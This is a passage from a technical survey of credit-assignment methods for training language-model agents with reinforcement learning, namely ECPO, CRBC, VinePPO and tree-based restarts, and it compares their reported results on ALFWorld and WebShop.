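Here $n_a$ is the number of times agents took action $a$, $\bar G_a$ is its average return, $\mu$ is the mean return at the state, and $\kappa$ is 2. In the example, the mean is 0.875, so A's value moves from 0.857 to 0.861 and B's from 1 to 0.917. The trainer divides the differences from the mean by their standard deviation and multiplies the result by a reliability weight. This weight depends mainly on how much of the variation in returns the choice of action explains.

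The published settings do not solve the problem in the example that motivates the method. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the difference that the previous step had reduced. The choice of action explains only 2 percent of the variation, which would make the credit negligible, but Li and colleagues set a minimum weight of 0.5 for every state that passes the four conditions. Action B ends up with a credit of +0.67, more than it had under GiGPO.

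ECPO still outperformed GiGPO overall. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it succeeded on 92.7 percent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 87.5 percent for GiGPO, and on 71.9 percent of WebShop tasks, compared with 64.6 percent. With 7 billion parameters, the gains were only 1.1 and 2.3 points. The action averages also reduced the spread of step advantages by 28 to 40 percent during training. Averaging over repeated uses of an action and discarding one-action groups may have helped more than the treatment of rare successes. On seven sets of search questions, the gain over GiGPO averaged 0.7 points, calculated from the individual scores. ECPO creates no new matches, so it can help less where states rarely repeat.

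### Passing evidence through shared later states

GiGPO judges an action only by what happened later in the same attempt. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, also use what happened in other attempts that reached the same later states. Suppose that two of eight attempts pass through a hallway. One goes to the kitchen and succeeds, and the other goes to the bedroom and fails. Of the six that never enter the hallway, three reach the kitchen and fail, and three reach the bedroom and succeed.

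In the hallway, GiGPO compares a return of 1 for going to the kitchen with a return of 0 for going to the bedroom, so it favours the kitchen. But only one of the four attempts that reached the kitchen succeeded, compared with three of the four that reached the bedroom. Ren and colleagues' method, CRBC, values the kitchen at 0.25 and the bedroom at 0.75, so it favours the bedroom.

To calculate such values, CRBC merges all attempts at a task into one network of states. A success has the value 1, a failure has the value 0, and every other state satisfies

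$$V(s) = \beta \sum_a \mu(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

Here $\mu$ is how often the attempts took each action in a state, $P$ is how often that action led to each next state, and $\beta$ is a discount of 0.98. The trainer solves these equations together. An action's credit is the value it leads to minus the value of the current state, scaled by the spread of credits in that state. States with only one observed action get no step-level credit.

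Early in training, only 12.9 percent of sampled visits could draw on evidence from all eight attempts when each attempt was judged by its own continuation, compared with 61.5 percent under CRBC. To isolate the effect on training, Ren and colleagues varied only how far evidence could pass through the network. Success on ALFWorld was 93.0 percent when evidence did not pass between attempts and 96.1 percent when it passed through the whole network. GiGPO scored 89.3 percent, so more than half of CRBC's 6.8-point lead comes from its other differences. On a visual Sokoban puzzle, CRBC reached 82.8 percent, compared with 76.6 for GiGPO and 46.5 for GRPO. The full advantage calculation took 0.33 seconds of a 187-second update.

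The values describe only the eight attempts, so if an action appears once and happens to lead to a good state, CRBC treats it as always doing so. Wrong merges do more harm in CRBC and ECPO than in GiGPO, because the first two average over all uses of an action in a state. In the kettle example, suppose a third attempt buys the $38 kettle and fails. In the merged group, buying then has an average return of 0.5 and going back has 0.81, so even the correct purchase gets less credit than leaving the page. More attempts in the same proportions would not correct this. CRBC can also carry the error back to every state that leads to the merged one. Both methods therefore need state descriptions that include everything that affects which action is right, such as what an agent is carrying.

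### Restarting from the same point

If trajectories do not reach the same state by chance, a trainer can sample several continuations from an intermediate point in one of them. VinePPO introduced this approach to language-model training in 2024 and uses the continuations to calculate the advantage of each reasoning step. Segment Policy Optimization does the same for each segment. The continuations come from the current policy, so there is no outdated completer and no PRM to exploit.

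Recovering the missing comparisons requires a lot of extra sampling. Sampling nine continuations from each step of a ten-step trajectory adds 90 partial trajectories. If each continuation runs for as many steps as the original had left, together they contain 9 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 495 steps, almost 50 times the original length. For an agent that works for 64 turns, the same procedure adds 576 partial trajectories and about 290 times the original number of turns. This helps explain why VinePPO trained so much more slowly than PRIME. Sampling only at segment boundaries, as Guo and colleagues do, requires fewer continuations.

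Tree-based sampling includes the branches in the main sample. Li and colleagues cite Tree-GRPO, from 2025, as an example for agents, and Ren and colleagues describe RTMC, a 2026 method that averages returns over such trees. Suppose a ten-step task begins with two attempts, and every attempt splits in two after step 3 and again after step 6. This produces eight endings in 50 steps, whereas eight separate attempts would take 80. However, the eight results are not statistically independent, because they depend on only two openings. Each branch point also provides only two continuations to compare, and steps between branch points still have no alternative.

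A trainer can restart a written solution from any token, because the text is the whole state. Restarting an agent also requires copying its environment. Copying is straightforward for many games and code sandboxes, but a trainer cannot undo a sent email or return a real customer to an earlier point in a conversation.

Simulated customers can be restarted, and *Not Every User Says It All* used this for diagnosis. The researchers copied 150 conversations at points where a customer's reply seemed to have lost a detail, and continued each copy four times for every response they tested. Asking once for a repeat raised the reward by 4.5 points, while asking after every incomplete reply raised it by only 1.3. An audit later found that 45 of the 150 cases had been wrongly labelled. In the other 105, asking once raised the reward by 3.0 points.

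### Which repair suits which task?

Three of the repairs have results for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same two environments:

| Study | Repair | Environment | GRPO | GiGPO | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | ProxMO | ALFWorld | 70.3% | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| Li and colleagues | ECPO | ALFWorld | 72.8% | 87.5% | 92.7% |
| Ren and colleagues | CRBC | ALFWorld | 77.7% | 89.3% | 96.1% |
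| Fang and colleagues | ProxMO | WebShop | 52.2% | 62.3% | 67.1% |
| Li and colleagues | ECPO | WebShop | 52.6% | 64.6% | 71.9% |
| Ren and colleagues | CRBC | WebShop | 71.1% | 75.8% | 81.5% |

The last column does not give a reliable ranking because GRPO's result on WebShop differs by 19 points between studies, far more than any repair gained over GiGPO. Within each study, the gains are similar, at 5 to 7 points on both environments.

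CRBC is the best-supported method for games and shops with structured observations, because the test of how far evidence spreads isolates its main idea. KnowGPO suits search questions with known answers that break down into separate facts, although most of its benefit depends on the reward for finding those facts. Agent-written states suit bookings and similar services, where a short list of details describes the situation. Restarts suit mathematics and environments that take little compute to copy, provided the trajectories are short enough to make restarting practical.

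None of these studies tests a way to recover the missing comparisons in open-ended conversation, long-form writing or research without a known answer. These tasks have no fixed list of facts or details to use as a key for matching states, and similar wording is a poor substitute. Trainers can still use the trajectory's advantage alone or add implicit step rewards, which do not need repeated states.
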